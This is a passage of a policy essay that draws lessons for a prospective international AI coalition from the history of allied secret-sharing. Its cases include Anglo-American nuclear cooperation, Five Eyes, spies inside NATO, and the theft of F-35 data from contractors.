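Britain built nuclear weapons despite the McMahon Act. Attlee's government secretly decided to do so in January 1947, after Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. William Penney, who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, led the design work. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952 and later developed a hydrogen bomb. Although the United States could stop sending information, Penney and his colleagues kept what they had already learned. An AI coalition would have the same problem with algorithmic secrets if it expelled a member.

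The two countries therefore spent years solving many of the same problems separately. When they compared their weapons in 1958, they found that their technology had developed in remarkably similar ways, according to Fakley. Britain, which was short of money, bore most of the cost of this duplication. The United States lost the chance to use British work and left its closest military ally uninformed about American plans for nuclear war while basing bombers in Britain.

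Exclusion did protect some secrets. Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research centre, and stayed in contact with Soviet intelligence until 1949. If the law had not ended full collaboration, he would probably have seen American weapons research from those years as well. The Joint Committee wrote in 1951 that it knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946, while Britain had suffered further breaches. That record was incomplete, because Hall had continued to pass on information about the hydrogen bomb after moving to Chicago.

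Requiring Britain to show American officers the evidence behind each clearance would have been a more precise remedy than the McMahon Act, which cut off almost everyone, including scientists who had worked at Los Alamos without leaking anything. The two governments could then have decided person by person, with a chance to stop Fuchs without excluding Penney. Fuchs might still have been cleared, since the evidence was thin and wartime officials were willing to take risks.

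The United States resumed sharing when its own needs changed. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American leaders feared they were falling behind in missile technology. By then, Britain had its own nuclear weapons and had tightened its vetting. Congress amended the law, and in July 1958 the two countries signed a mutual defence agreement that allowed them to exchange weapons designs. Better British security may have made the agreement easier to accept, but Britain also had more to offer than in 1946, partly because being excluded had forced it to develop weapons itself.

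## Five Eyes, a small intelligence-sharing alliance

In March 1946, Britain and the United States agreed to share almost everything they learned by intercepting other countries' communications. The agreement, later known as UKUSA, is the foundation of the Five Eyes alliance. According to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), it was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The alliance has not admitted any members since, so its history shows how well a small coalition keeps secrets over decades.

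### What the founders agreed to share

The founders agreed to share intelligence more freely than the methods of producing it. Under the draft of November 1945, reproduced in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), each government would give the other its intercepted messages, decryptions and translations, and could make an exception only if the other agreed. But either could withhold a codebreaking method when its own interests required, as long as it notified the other and described the method well enough to convey its importance.

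The revision in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) kept both rules, so two governments that trusted each other with nearly all their intelligence could still withhold some methods. An AI coalition could similarly share a model's answers but not the algorithmic secrets behind it.

They also adopted common rules for handling shared intelligence. Under NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), people could see an item only if they needed it for their work and had been "indoctrinated", or told about the source and its secrecy. Each government had to keep the number of indoctrinated people to an absolute minimum and tell the other roughly how many there were in each department. The duty of secrecy never expired, even if a newspaper published the information. Before attacking a target found through codebreaking, commanders were supposed to send reconnaissance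 or arrange some other cover so that the enemy would not guess the source.

By 1953, the common rules were a minimum that either government could exceed, according to NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953). A minimum standard is useful if thieves target the weakest member, because it limits how weak that member can be. But each government still investigated its own staff, so the rules did not fully solve the problem that had let Fuchs into Los Alamos.

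Each government also stationed liaison officers with the other. They normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced intelligence, except those holding information the host did not exchange. Liaison officers can notice careless security, but they can also pass both countries' secrets to an enemy. Kim Philby, who represented British intelligence to the CIA and FBI in Washington from 1949 to 1951, was a Soviet agent.

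Neither founder could deal with a third country on the subject unless the other agreed. Both also promised to keep the agreement's existence secret. GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge the agreement until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

### How the smaller members fitted in

Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the original agreement, but the founders did not treat them as third countries. In September 1946, Canada asked for access to American intelligence. According to minutes kept by USCIB, the American communications intelligence board, a Canadian official said his country wanted to feel free to request any decrypted material, but he did not quite see the need for a formal agreement.

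The three smaller countries eventually got closer access, but it was conditional and not equal to the founders'. Britain required all three to accept its handling regulations and would cooperate only as long as they followed them. Under originator control, neither founder could normally give them the other's intelligence without the other's consent. The founders also passed on only technical material relevant to each country's tasks, and the director of the NSA or GCHQ decided what was relevant.

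In Melbourne, British, Australian and New Zealand staff worked together in a single codebreaking centre under the Australian defence department. GCHQ controlled its technical work, and NSA posted liaison officers there. A joint centre has fewer buildings to protect than three national ones, and this one also let the larger partners see how the smaller ones worked. By the mid-1950s, NSA and the Melbourne centre exchanged material directly on shared tasks, though each could withhold items in special circumstances. A few years earlier, the United States had refused to send Australia any classified material.

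### Australia's suspension and return

The evidence against Australia came from Venona, an American project that decrypted Soviet intelligence telegrams from the 1940s. According to Wilson (2009), American officials kept Venona secret from President Truman because FBI director J. Edgar Hoover thought Truman would tell the CIA, which Hoover believed Soviet agents had penetrated. But they shared much of it with MI5, which informed Prime Minister Attlee.

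In November 1947, the Americans told MI5 about a telegram that showed British secrets had leaked, probably through Australia's Department of External Affairs. The leaked documents included British studies of post-war strategy. Attlee sent the head of MI5, Percy Sillitoe, to warn the Australian prime minister, Ben Chifley, but Sillitoe was not allowed to explain how Britain knew.

Chifley was sceptical. Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia* records that his officials accounted for the files and found nothing incriminating. Britain then got American permission to tell Chifley and two of his ministers about Venona. Originator control had protected the source but delayed the investigation by keeping the best evidence from the government that had to act on it.

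On 20 May 1948, the United States banned the transfer of classified information to Australia. The leaks were one reason, but the US Navy had also objected in February to giving Australia information on guided missiles, partly because it distrusted the Labor government's politics and its links to trade unions. Britain was developing missiles with Australia and wanted the Americans to supply both countries, so the ban also hurt a British project. Britain could not simply pass the information on, because a policy document published by the State Department required British officials to seek American consent before releasing American secrets to other nations.

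Chifley and his external affairs minister, H. V. Evatt, initially opposed creating a separate security service, according to the history website Honest History. They gave way under American and British pressure. With MI5's help, the government founded the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) on 16 March 1949. The magazine Overland describes ASIO's original purpose as tracing the leaks, an investigation its officers called "the Case".

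ASIO suspected Walter Clayton, a member of the Communist Party of Australia, of running the spy ring. Waterford (2014), in *Secrets within secrets*, notes that Clayton may have collected information more for the party than for Moscow. Australia never prosecuted anyone for the leaks, partly because a trial might have exposed Venona.

The United States gradually resumed sharing after ASIO's creation. It is hard to know how much ASIO contributed to this, because Australian voters replaced Chifley in December 1949 with Robert Menzies, a strongly anti-communist prime minister whom Washington trusted more. ASIO also did not make Australia secure. Its official historian, Blaxland (2016), reports in *Australia's Secret Cold War* that Soviet intelligence officers recruited and ran agents in the country for many years afterwards.

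Still, the suspension worked better than the McMahon Act, which did not specify how Britain could regain access. Australia knew what its allies wanted, and they helped it comply. Australia also needed a continuing supply of new information, which the United States could withhold. An AI coalition could put the same pressure on a member by suspending its hosted access.

Venona itself leaked through the two largest members. William Weisband, a linguist with the US Army's codebreakers, almost certainly told Soviet intelligence about the project before the ban on Australia, and Philby learned of it in 1949. The United States was therefore punishing Australia for a leak while Soviet intelligence was learning about America's most secret counterintelligence work.

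### Five later leaks

Five of the best-known leaks from the alliance since the 1960s came from people with very different jobs.

| Source | Member | Access | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Prime | Britain | Linguist, later a section head at GCHQ | Told Soviet intelligence about codebreaking operations, 1968–77 |
| Jeffrey Delisle | Canada | Naval intelligence officer using a network shared by the five members | Sold reports to Russian military intelligence, 2007–12 |
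| Edward Snowden | United States | NSA contractor and systems administrator | Gave journalists a huge collection of files, 2013 |
| Cameron Ortis | Canada | Civilian head of a secret police intelligence unit | Sent secrets to targets of police investigations, 2015 |
| Jack Teixeira | United States | Junior computer technician in the Air National Guard | Posted reports in online chat groups, 2022–23 |

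Snowden and Teixeira had wide access because they worked on computer systems, not because they analyzed intelligence. The 1946 rule that people should see only what they need is harder to enforce on a computer network than with paper files, since technicians can often reach material that a senior analyst would have to request. An AI laboratory has the same problem with the staff who maintain the machines that hold its model weights.

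A leak from one member often exposes the others' secrets. The British government told a court in 2013 that files from Snowden's collection included about 58,000 highly classified British documents. Much of what Delisle sold came from Canada's allies, because he had access to their reports.

But the members also helped each other find leakers. The FBI warned Canada about Delisle. Canadian police discovered Ortis's messages on the laptop of a man whom American authorities had arrested for selling encrypted phones to criminals. No agency noticed Prime's spying until 1982, five years after he left GCHQ, when his wife told the police who were investigating him for sexually assaulting girls.

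Two of the five leakers were Canadian, although Canada has only about an eighth of the American population. However, a list of famous cases is a poor basis for comparing rates. If Canada had an eighth as many cleared people as the United States, or about half a million, the rate derived from Herbig's data would imply about eight offenders between 1990 and 2015. Delisle and Ortis both began in that period, and even with a few unlisted cases, the total would be below eight.

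This comparison is rough, because Canada probably has fewer than half a million cleared people and the American database counts failed attempts that Canadian records might miss. But it gives no clear reason to think cleared Canadians are more likely to leak than cleared Americans.

The United States has almost certainly lost more in total. Besides Snowden and Teixeira, its leakers include the naval radioman John Walker, and Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who betrayed many of the West's agents in the Soviet Union. The other four members have about 140 million people in total, and the United States has about 340 million. If clearances were proportional to population, excluding all four would remove less than a third of the alliance's people with clearances. The alliance would also lose their intelligence, their listening posts and the agencies that sometimes detect spying by Americans.

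### Why states share despite the risk of betrayal

*Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (James Igoe Walsh, 2007) explains how governments share secrets with partners who might betray them. A government that sends intelligence can invent it, exaggerate it or leave out inconvenient parts. A government that receives it can pass it to another country, or have a spy in its ranks who does. Secrecy makes both kinds of betrayal hard to detect. It also makes cheating less likely to damage a government's reputation, because the victim may have to reveal the secret to prove the complaint.

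Walsh argues that states can reduce the danger by accepting some hierarchy. A dominant state makes most of the important decisions and monitors its partner, and provides intelligence, money or protection in return. This is worthwhile when cooperation is valuable, betrayal would do serious harm and monitoring doesn't take too many resources. If partners specialise, they gain more from each other but also become more vulnerable. A country that relies on an ally for all its satellite images has few other sources if the ally stops sending them.

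His clearest example is the organisation that Reinhard Gehlen, a former German general, ran in West Germany after the Second World War. The United States needed its knowledge of the Soviet bloc but did not trust its staff, many of whom had served the Nazi regime. So the CIA paid for much of its work, put American officers in each department, received its reports and demanded the names of its employees. The arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

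This monitoring made cooperation possible, but it did not keep Soviet spies out. Heinz Felfe, a former SS officer, joined the organisation in 1951 and rose to lead its work against Soviet espionage while secretly working for Moscow. West German authorities did not arrest him until 1961. The American officers could see the organisation's payroll and reports, but they could not tell from these whom an employee was meeting.

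Britain accepted much less hierarchy. Walsh thinks the Americans were less worried because the two countries' interests were closer, and because they knew Soviet spies had penetrated their own government too. Some of what leaked through Britain might have reached Moscow through Washington anyway. But a second source could still have added to the damage, as with Fuchs and Greenglass.

Walsh wrote before the governments released the UKUSA papers, which support only part of his account. They contain the common security rules and limits on distribution that he expected. But he believed the agreement gave each country its own region to cover, whereas NSA papers from 1955 describe one-sided allocation of major tasks as "undesirable and impracticable". The two agencies were supposed to remove duplication by agreement instead.

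The released rules also treat the two founders, the United States and Britain, largely as equals. American influence over Britain came mainly from a bigger budget and more intelligence to offer. The founders ranked much more clearly above the smaller members, who had to accept rules they had not written.

How hard it is to monitor an AI coalition depends heavily on what its members share. A provider of hosted access can record every request. If an ally holds the weights, the lead state would need inspectors inside the ally's data centre, much as the CIA needed officers inside Gehlen's headquarters. Many allies would object, and judging by Felfe's career, inspectors could still miss a determined insider.

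### Why there are still only five

Several politicians have suggested adding members. In 2020, Taro Kono, then Japan's defence minister, said that his country could become close enough to the alliance for people to call it the "Six Eyes". In 2021, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked for a report on the benefits and risks of sharing more with Japan, South Korea, India and Germany. None of the four has joined, though all would bring useful intelligence, especially on China, North Korea or Russia.

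Each candidate has its own difficulties. Japan had no general system for vetting people in private companies until it passed a clearance law in 2024. India buys Russian weapons and has long cooperated with Moscow. Germany arrested one of its foreign intelligence officers in 2022 on suspicion of spying for Russia. South Korea shares the allies' concern about North Korea, but its policy towards Pyongyang can change greatly after an election.

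These problems cannot be the whole explanation, because the existing members have also had serious spy cases. But they share a language and decades of common procedures, and their staff have worked together for years. A new member would have to build all of this, while the old members would risk exposing their sources immediately. Even so, the United States withholds some secrets from the old members by marking them NOFORN, meaning that foreigners may not see them. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) proposed removing this restriction for Five Eyes staff who already work inside American intelligence agencies.

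Originator control makes enlargement harder. If a report contains British, Canadian and Australian intelligence, the United States would normally need the consent of all three governments to show it to Japan. Five members form ten pairs of governments that need to trust each other, nine form 36, and fourteen form 91. Common rules reduce the work, but each supplier still has more recipients to worry about in a larger group.

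The United States can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing selected intelligence with a country directly. It can tell Japan what it knows about a North Korean missile without giving Japan access to British codebreaking. This brings much of the benefit of enlargement with less risk, so there is less reason to add a sixth full member.

The five also cooperate in wider groups. Documents leaked by Snowden describe the Nine Eyes, which adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Fourteen Eyes also includes Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Members of the Fourteen Eyes share intelligence on agreed subjects, originally the Soviet armed forces and later also terrorism. They do not get the routine access to each other's products and methods that UKUSA provides.

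Belonging to an outer group doesn't protect a country from surveillance by its partners either. UKUSA's definition of foreign communications excluded those of the United States and the Commonwealth, so spying on each other fell outside the agreement's scope. Germany had no such arrangement. In 2013, its government complained that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but failed to get an agreement ruling out future American spying.

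A separate Pacific group includes South Korea and India. According to NSA documents that The Intercept published in 2018, Japan declined to join because it feared its participation might become public. Those documents themselves became public through a leak, so Japan had reason to worry. Leaks expose a coalition's secrets, and a record of them may also deter countries it wants as members.

This design has helped the five countries expand their work together, including joint statements on AI, without admitting a sixth. It is a useful precedent for an AI coalition whose outer ring only uses the models, since a country can also use intelligence without knowing how it was obtained.

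### When allies distrust Washington

Discussions of intelligence sharing usually focus on whether the United States can trust its partners. In 2010, WikiLeaks published masses of classified American documents. Webb then asked, in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of Walsh's later book, whether those partners might begin to distrust Washington and share less.

Some countries have limited the intelligence they share for reasons other than leaks. In October 2025, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they gave the Americans because they worried about the political use of intelligence and about human rights. The following month, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sending the United States intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. British officials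 reportedly feared that the United States would use it for military strikes they considered illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, disputed the report.

By September 2026, American allies were generally moving towards greater autonomy in intelligence, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). But small countries would struggle to replace American satellites and codebreaking, so they are more likely to withhold particular items of intelligence than to leave Five Eyes.

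The United States has also withheld information from its closest allies. CBS News reported that in July 2025 Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard barred agencies from sharing intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with foreign governments, including the other Five Eyes members.

In November 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth restricted some defence cooperation with Canada. Pajhwok Afghan News's *US imposes new curbs on defence ties with Canada* (2026) reports that the restrictions apparently did not affect intelligence sharing. Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth issues new restrictions on US-Canadian defense partnership*, said that they did not change formal activity but discouraged informal contacts without permission. Informal contacts matter in intelligence work because officers are more likely to share a suspicion with a foreign colleague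 they know.

In Walsh's account, a dominant state has to reassure its partners that it will not exploit its position. UKUSA gives them some protection against American officials passing their intelligence to other countries, but originator control does not necessarily stop the United States from using it in ways they oppose. Allies cannot inspect how the White House uses their intelligence, so their main defence is to share less. Allies in an AI coalition could also share less if they feared that Washington would use their data or research for military operations they rejected, even if nobody leaked anything.

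## NATO, a large alliance with shared secrets

NATO, the military alliance of North America and Europe, began in 1949 with twelve members and now has 32. Members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so they have to plan their defence together and keep the plans secret. Most of NATO's intelligence comes from its members, and each decides what to send to a headquarters where 31 other governments have staff.

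The invented figures for a lead state and its ordinary allies show why a member might withhold information. If the lead state has a 0.20 chance of a leak over five years, each of 31 allies has a 0.03 chance, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.69. The allies add 0.93 to the expected number of leaks. Sharing a secret with all 31 therefore adds 93 points of expected damage if losing it would do 100 points of damage, but less than 5 if losing it would do only 5. A government that weighed each item this way would share a lot of minor information with NATO and very little of its most valuable information.

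### Common rules, national vetting

NATO classifies information at four levels according to how much harm disclosure would do: RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET (NATO, 2002). Under NATO's security directive, COSMIC TOP SECRET applies to information whose disclosure would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to the alliance.

Each member has a national security authority responsible for protecting NATO's secrets in that country. In Bulgaria, this is the State Commission on Information Security. It inspects civilian and military bodies at every level and makes sure that everyone who needs access to NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above has passed a background check. It also authorises the central registries that track COSMIC TOP SECRET documents, and checks that emergency plans would keep documents out of hostile hands.

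As in Five Eyes, NATO members agree on minimum security rules, including originator control, and each government applies them to its own citizens. NATO's Office of Security inspects these national systems but does not vet officers itself, so Bulgaria, for example, vets its own.

Countries that want to join NATO must first build a system for protecting shared secrets. Under the Membership Action Plan, which NATO introduced in 1999, a candidate should have safeguards for the most sensitive information in place by the time it joins. For formerly communist countries, this usually meant a new secrecy law and a new authority to enforce it. Bulgaria passed its law in 2002, two years before it joined.

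They also had to decide which officials to trust. Rejecting everyone who had belonged to the Communist Party would have excluded many experienced people. According to Leivat, NATO members agreed that party membership would not automatically disqualify someone, but that attending one of the party's elite schools would. Russian intelligence officers then advised their agents to conceal such schooling. Enforcing the rule depended on having records to check, and many Soviet records were in Moscow.

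### Rainer Rupp

Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, went to work at NATO's headquarters in Brussels in 1977. He was already an agent of the Stasi, East Germany's security agency, which called him Topaz. At his trial, Rupp said that for more than a decade he had taken documents out of the headquarters, photographed them at home and delivered them to the Stasi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994). He stopped only when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

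Some of the documents were COSMIC TOP SECRET, according to the German Spy Museum's *The life of a master spy*. The Stasi forwarded material to Moscow and had to hire extra typists and translators to keep up with it, according to an interview with Rupp in The Berliner. NATO's registries did little to stop him, because a registry can show who signed for a document and whether they returned it, but not whether they photographed it.

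People knew about Rupp's left-wing views as a young man but dismissed them as youthful enthusiasm, he told the magazine. Western investigators realised how much had leaked only after East Germany collapsed, and at first they looked for a ring of spies. Clues in Stasi files led them to Rupp, and German authorities arrested him and his British wife during a visit to Germany in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germany Arrests Top NATO Official, British Wife in Spy Case*. He might have continued spying until he retired if East Germany had survived.

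A court in Düsseldorf sentenced Rupp to 12 years for treason. Prosecutors called it the worst espionage case in NATO's history, but the damage is hard to assess because the war NATO was planning for never came. If it had, the Soviet Union would have known a great deal about how NATO meant to fight. Rupp claims that he helped keep the peace by assuring the Stasi during a war scare in 1983 that NATO was not about to attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though an alliance with purely defensive plans might benefit if its enemy believed they were defensive.

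### Herman Simm

Herman Simm joined Estonia's defence ministry in 1995 and spied for Russia for 12 years. He was already a Russian agent when he became head of the country's new national security authority in 2001. Estonia was preparing to join NATO and needed such a body to protect classified communications with its allies.

After Estonia joined NATO in 2004, Simm had access to most of the classified NATO documents it received. He also had "an intimate knowledge of its procedures" (Lobjakas, 2009, *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*). He gave Russia about 3,000 pages, according to *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians* in Maclean's. Most of the pages concerned Estonia's defence policy, defence systems and foreign relations, and NATO's communication systems.

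*Der Spiegel*, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy “Most Damaging in Alliance History”*, reported that he also betrayed the names of Western spies. A classified 141-page NATO damage report ranked him among the most damaging spies in the alliance's history. Estonia belonged to NATO for only about the last four and a half of his 12 years as a spy.

Simm lost his post as head of the authority in 2006. The Warsaw Institute says he remained an adviser at the ministry and could still copy documents for Russia. He met Russian intelligence officers several times a year in other European countries, and one of these officers led Western services to him. The Estonian security police gathered evidence with help from allies and arrested him on 21 September 2008. He pleaded guilty and received a sentence of twelve and a half years.

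The chairman of the Estonian parliament's defence committee said it was a good sign that the country's services and procedures had worked well to find Simm. That seems generous, since finding him took 12 years and a lead from one of his handlers. Neither Rupp nor Simm was caught through a routine inspection, although both worked inside the system NATO had built to protect its secrets.

Simm's job exposed a weakness in relying on national authorities. NATO's inspectors depended on officials like him to tell them whether the rules were working, and his department also issued security clearances. An AI coalition would have the same problem if a spy ran the vetting for an ally's laboratories. Dividing these duties between two agencies would help. The Estonian Security Police took on security checks in the armed forces from 2009, but the law behind this change took effect in 2008 and may not have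 been a response to the case.

### Whether new members are the main danger

Long-standing members can also be a source of leaks, so Simm's case alone doesn't show that new members are the main danger. West Germany had belonged to NATO for 22 years when Rupp started work in Brussels, and the best-known arrests of 2026 also involved citizens of long-standing members.

In February, Greece, a NATO member since 1952, arrested an air force colonel after a tip from a foreign intelligence service. To Vima cited media reports that he had confessed to spying for China and had passed on highly sensitive information about NATO. The government gazette published his dismissal on 9 November (Χατζηγιάννης, 2026, *Αποτάχθηκε o Έλληνας σμήναρχος που κατηγορήθηκε για κατασκοπεία υπερ της Κίνας*). In July, Belgian authorities arrested a Canadian intern on suspicion of spying inside NATO's operational headquarters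 (ABC News, 2026, *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters*).

On 10 November, British police arrested the third suspect, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, on suspicion of spying for Russia. Tyner was a US Army personnel officer at the headquarters of NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps in England, which is led by Britain and involves twenty countries. Jawor (2026), in *Worked at NATO and spied for Russia?*, cites reports that he could see NATO SECRET material.

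He had allegedly been talking to British agents without knowing who they were, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US names officer at NATO headquarters arrested on suspicion of spying for Russia*. Miller and Cook (2026) report in *U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified* that an American official said no information was thought to have reached Russia. The Kremlin denied any connection to him.

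According to Nieberg (2026), in *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*, Britain expected to charge Tyner first, but the United States asked for custody and claimed primary jurisdiction. An AI coalition with shared laboratories would benefit from agreeing in advance which country prosecutes a foreign member of staff.

Courts may yet clear some of these people, and there are too few arrests to tell which members are most likely to leak. Half of NATO's members joined in 1999 or later, but the older half includes almost all the most populous countries and probably supplies most of the staff with access to secrets. It would therefore produce most of the spies even if newer members were somewhat less careful. The lead state can learn much less from when a country joined than from how that country vets its staff and what they can see.

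### Smaller meetings and restricted subjects

Sometimes the worry is that a government itself will pass on secrets. In March 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had regularly briefed his Russian counterpart during breaks in European Union meetings. Szijjártó first called this "fake news", then acknowledged consulting Russia and other countries before or after such meetings, which he called perfectly natural (Erling, 2026, *Lithuania warned in 2019 that Hungary posed NATO and EU leak risk*).

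These were not NATO meetings, but some NATO members had already become careful around Hungarian officials. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, said his country had tried to keep Hungarians out of sensitive meetings before NATO's 2023 summit in Vilnius. A NATO diplomat said allies did not discuss certain plans related to Ukraine in front of Hungarian officials, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). The diplomat said this was mainly because Hungary took no part in the military support and training involved. Another source thought Hungary behaved much more responsibly in NATO than in the European Union.

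The evidence that Hungary leaked NATO information is thin. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Lithuania had asked for Hungary's exclusion from a NATO meeting in 2019, but Lithuania's ambassador to NATO at the time did not remember such a request. Landsbergis described another ally's concerns about Hungarian leaks as "guesses".

Formal exclusion would also have been difficult. NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and alliance decisions require every member's agreement. At Vilnius, the members approved thousands of pages of secret plans for defending Europe. Allies could keep Hungary out of some of the preparations, but its government had to agree to the final plans.

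It is easier for allies to meet in smaller groups. An anonymous official told Politico that less loyal states were the main reason most of the relevant European diplomacy had moved into such groups, including one made up of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026). The United States can also exclude an ally from a single project, as it did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme.

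Hungary has since changed its government. By July 2026, the new defence minister was promising to close the door on Russia and saying that Hungary had to rebuild its allies' trust, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Budapest 'closing the door' on Russia, Hungary's defense minister says*. An election can make a member more or less reliable.

Members normally share their most sensitive intelligence with one ally at a time or in small groups. NATO as a whole tends to get conclusions with less detail about the sources. This protects the sources but can make the conclusions less persuasive, because allies that cannot examine the evidence have to trust the country that supplied it. In November 2021, Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors on signs that Russia might invade Ukraine. The French and German governments remained sceptical until shortly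 before the invasion. Many Europeans remembered false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

Access to nuclear secrets is more restricted. Ministers from every member except France discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group. Atomic information released to NATO carries an additional marking, ATOMAL, described in the U.S. Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*. People need separate authorisation to see this information. It helps allies plan and train but does not include American weapon designs, which the United States shares with Britain under their 1958 agreement.

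The United States also keeps nuclear bombs at several European bases. American troops guard them, and allied pilots could drop them in a war only if the president authorised it. Host countries can therefore take part in using the weapons without learning how to build them.

### Whether NATO ever receives the best secrets

A wide alliance probably does not leak some of its members' best secrets because these restrictions keep it from receiving them. Neither Rupp nor Simm is known to have passed on bomb designs or the methods of American codebreakers, and neither had a job that was likely to expose him to them.

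But Rupp photographed documents at NATO's highest level of classification. Members could not have protected all such material by withholding it from one another, because countries that intend to fight together have to share their plans. They also need common communication systems, which Simm helped Russia understand. If Simm did betray Western spies, at least one new member had also learned secrets that were not needed for joint war planning.

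Withholding a secret from the rest of NATO works best when the member that holds it can use it alone, and withholding it doesn't prevent leaks within that country. The training methods of a jointly built AI model would be more like a joint war plan, which people can't carry out without knowing what it contains.

### What NATO gained from having many members

Wide membership brings NATO bases and troops that no small group could replace. Just over 12,000 American military and civilian staff are stationed in Britain, mainly at air bases, according to *US soldier accused of spying for Russia Was in unit preparing for Putin attack* (Cook, 2026). The corps where Tyner worked is one of two pools of troops that NATO's top commander in Europe could send to the Baltic states or Poland if Russia attacked. Although its allies distrusted it, Hungary hosted a headquarters at Székesfehérvár and contributed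 significantly to peacekeeping in Kosovo, Daily News Hungary reports.

NATO's common standards allow one country's aircraft to refuel from another's tankers, and one army to use another's ammunition. Many of these standards are public, since manufacturers need to know them. A large membership also gives the alliance political weight. After 11 September 2001, all nineteen countries then in NATO treated the attacks on the United States as an attack on them all.

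The United States gets most of these benefits while sharing few of its best secrets. A country can host an air base without seeing the intelligence that aircraft based there collect. Allies that contribute troops need to know more, because a corps cannot defend Lithuania without knowing the plan for defending it.

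## Shared weapons technology in the F-35 and AUKUS programmes

Joint weapons programmes are closer to a shared AI project than intelligence alliances are, because the secrets in these programmes are technical. An ally cannot build part of a fighter aircraft without the drawings and manufacturing instructions. Private companies hold most of the secrets and pass some on to their suppliers. The United States has led two joint weapons programmes with close allies. One produced the F-35 stealth fighter, and the other is AUKUS, a pact with Britain and Australia, announced in 2021, to build nuclear-powered submarines and develop other advanced military technology.

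### The F-35's partners and suppliers

Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway and Turkey. Together they contributed about $5 billion, a small fraction of the total. Britain paid about $2 billion and, as the only top-tier partner, had the most influence over the design. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million, while the other five paid less than $200 million each.

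In many joint arms programmes, each government's industry gets work in proportion to what the government pays. The F-35's organisers wanted companies to compete on price and quality instead, though partner governments still expected contracts. British firms make about 15% of each aircraft by value. According to Shane Harris's account in The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (2014), more than a thousand firms work on the aircraft, besides Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, and its two main subcontractors.

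With that many suppliers, the number of member states has little effect on the risk. Suppose that 1,000 suppliers hold useful data and each has a 0.1% chance of losing it each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 63%. Expelling a country with 100 of those suppliers would lower it only to about 59%. The parts would still have to be made, and if 100 firms elsewhere took over the work with the same risk, the chance would stay at 63%.

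### Data stolen from contractors

In April 2009, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. According to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, they had been getting in through the networks of two or three contractors since at least 2007. Harris dates the first break-ins to late 2006. He writes that investigators traced them to China, and that the spies had also penetrated subcontractors in several countries.

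When a US Air Force investigator asked Lockheed Martin for a laptop to examine, its lawyers gave him a new one that had never been connected to the company's network. Harris suggests that Lockheed feared a proper investigation would show how weak its defences were. The company cooperated only after angry generals insisted, and investigators then found that intruders had broken in repeatedly.

Fox News' *Official* reports that an anonymous defence official said the intruders had obtained no classified information, and that Lockheed said it knew of no one who ever had. The most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection. This does not quite agree with Harris, who describes contractors' computers as full of highly classified information.

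Even if the official was right, the loss was serious. Breaking Defense (2013) reported that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, told a Senate hearing in June 2013 that he was confident the classified material was well protected but "not at all confident" about the unclassified material. He thought that such thefts reduced rivals' costs and development time. Several terabytes of unclassified drawings can show how engineers solved thousands of ordinary problems, although a single drawing may reveal very little. An AI laboratory's records of routine experiments could help a competitor in the same way, even if its best methods were stored more securely.

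Nobody outside China knows how much the data helped. China has since built stealth fighters that look rather like the F-35, but aircraft designed for the same job tend to look alike. In ABC News' *Pentagon investigates after China obtains parts from F-35 stealth fighter jet* (2026), Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that constant updates to American weapons counteract old thefts. His argument is more convincing for software than for the aircraft's shape, which accounts for much of its stealth and will hardly change in decades of service. Stolen AI model weights would lose their value much sooner than stolen data about that shape.

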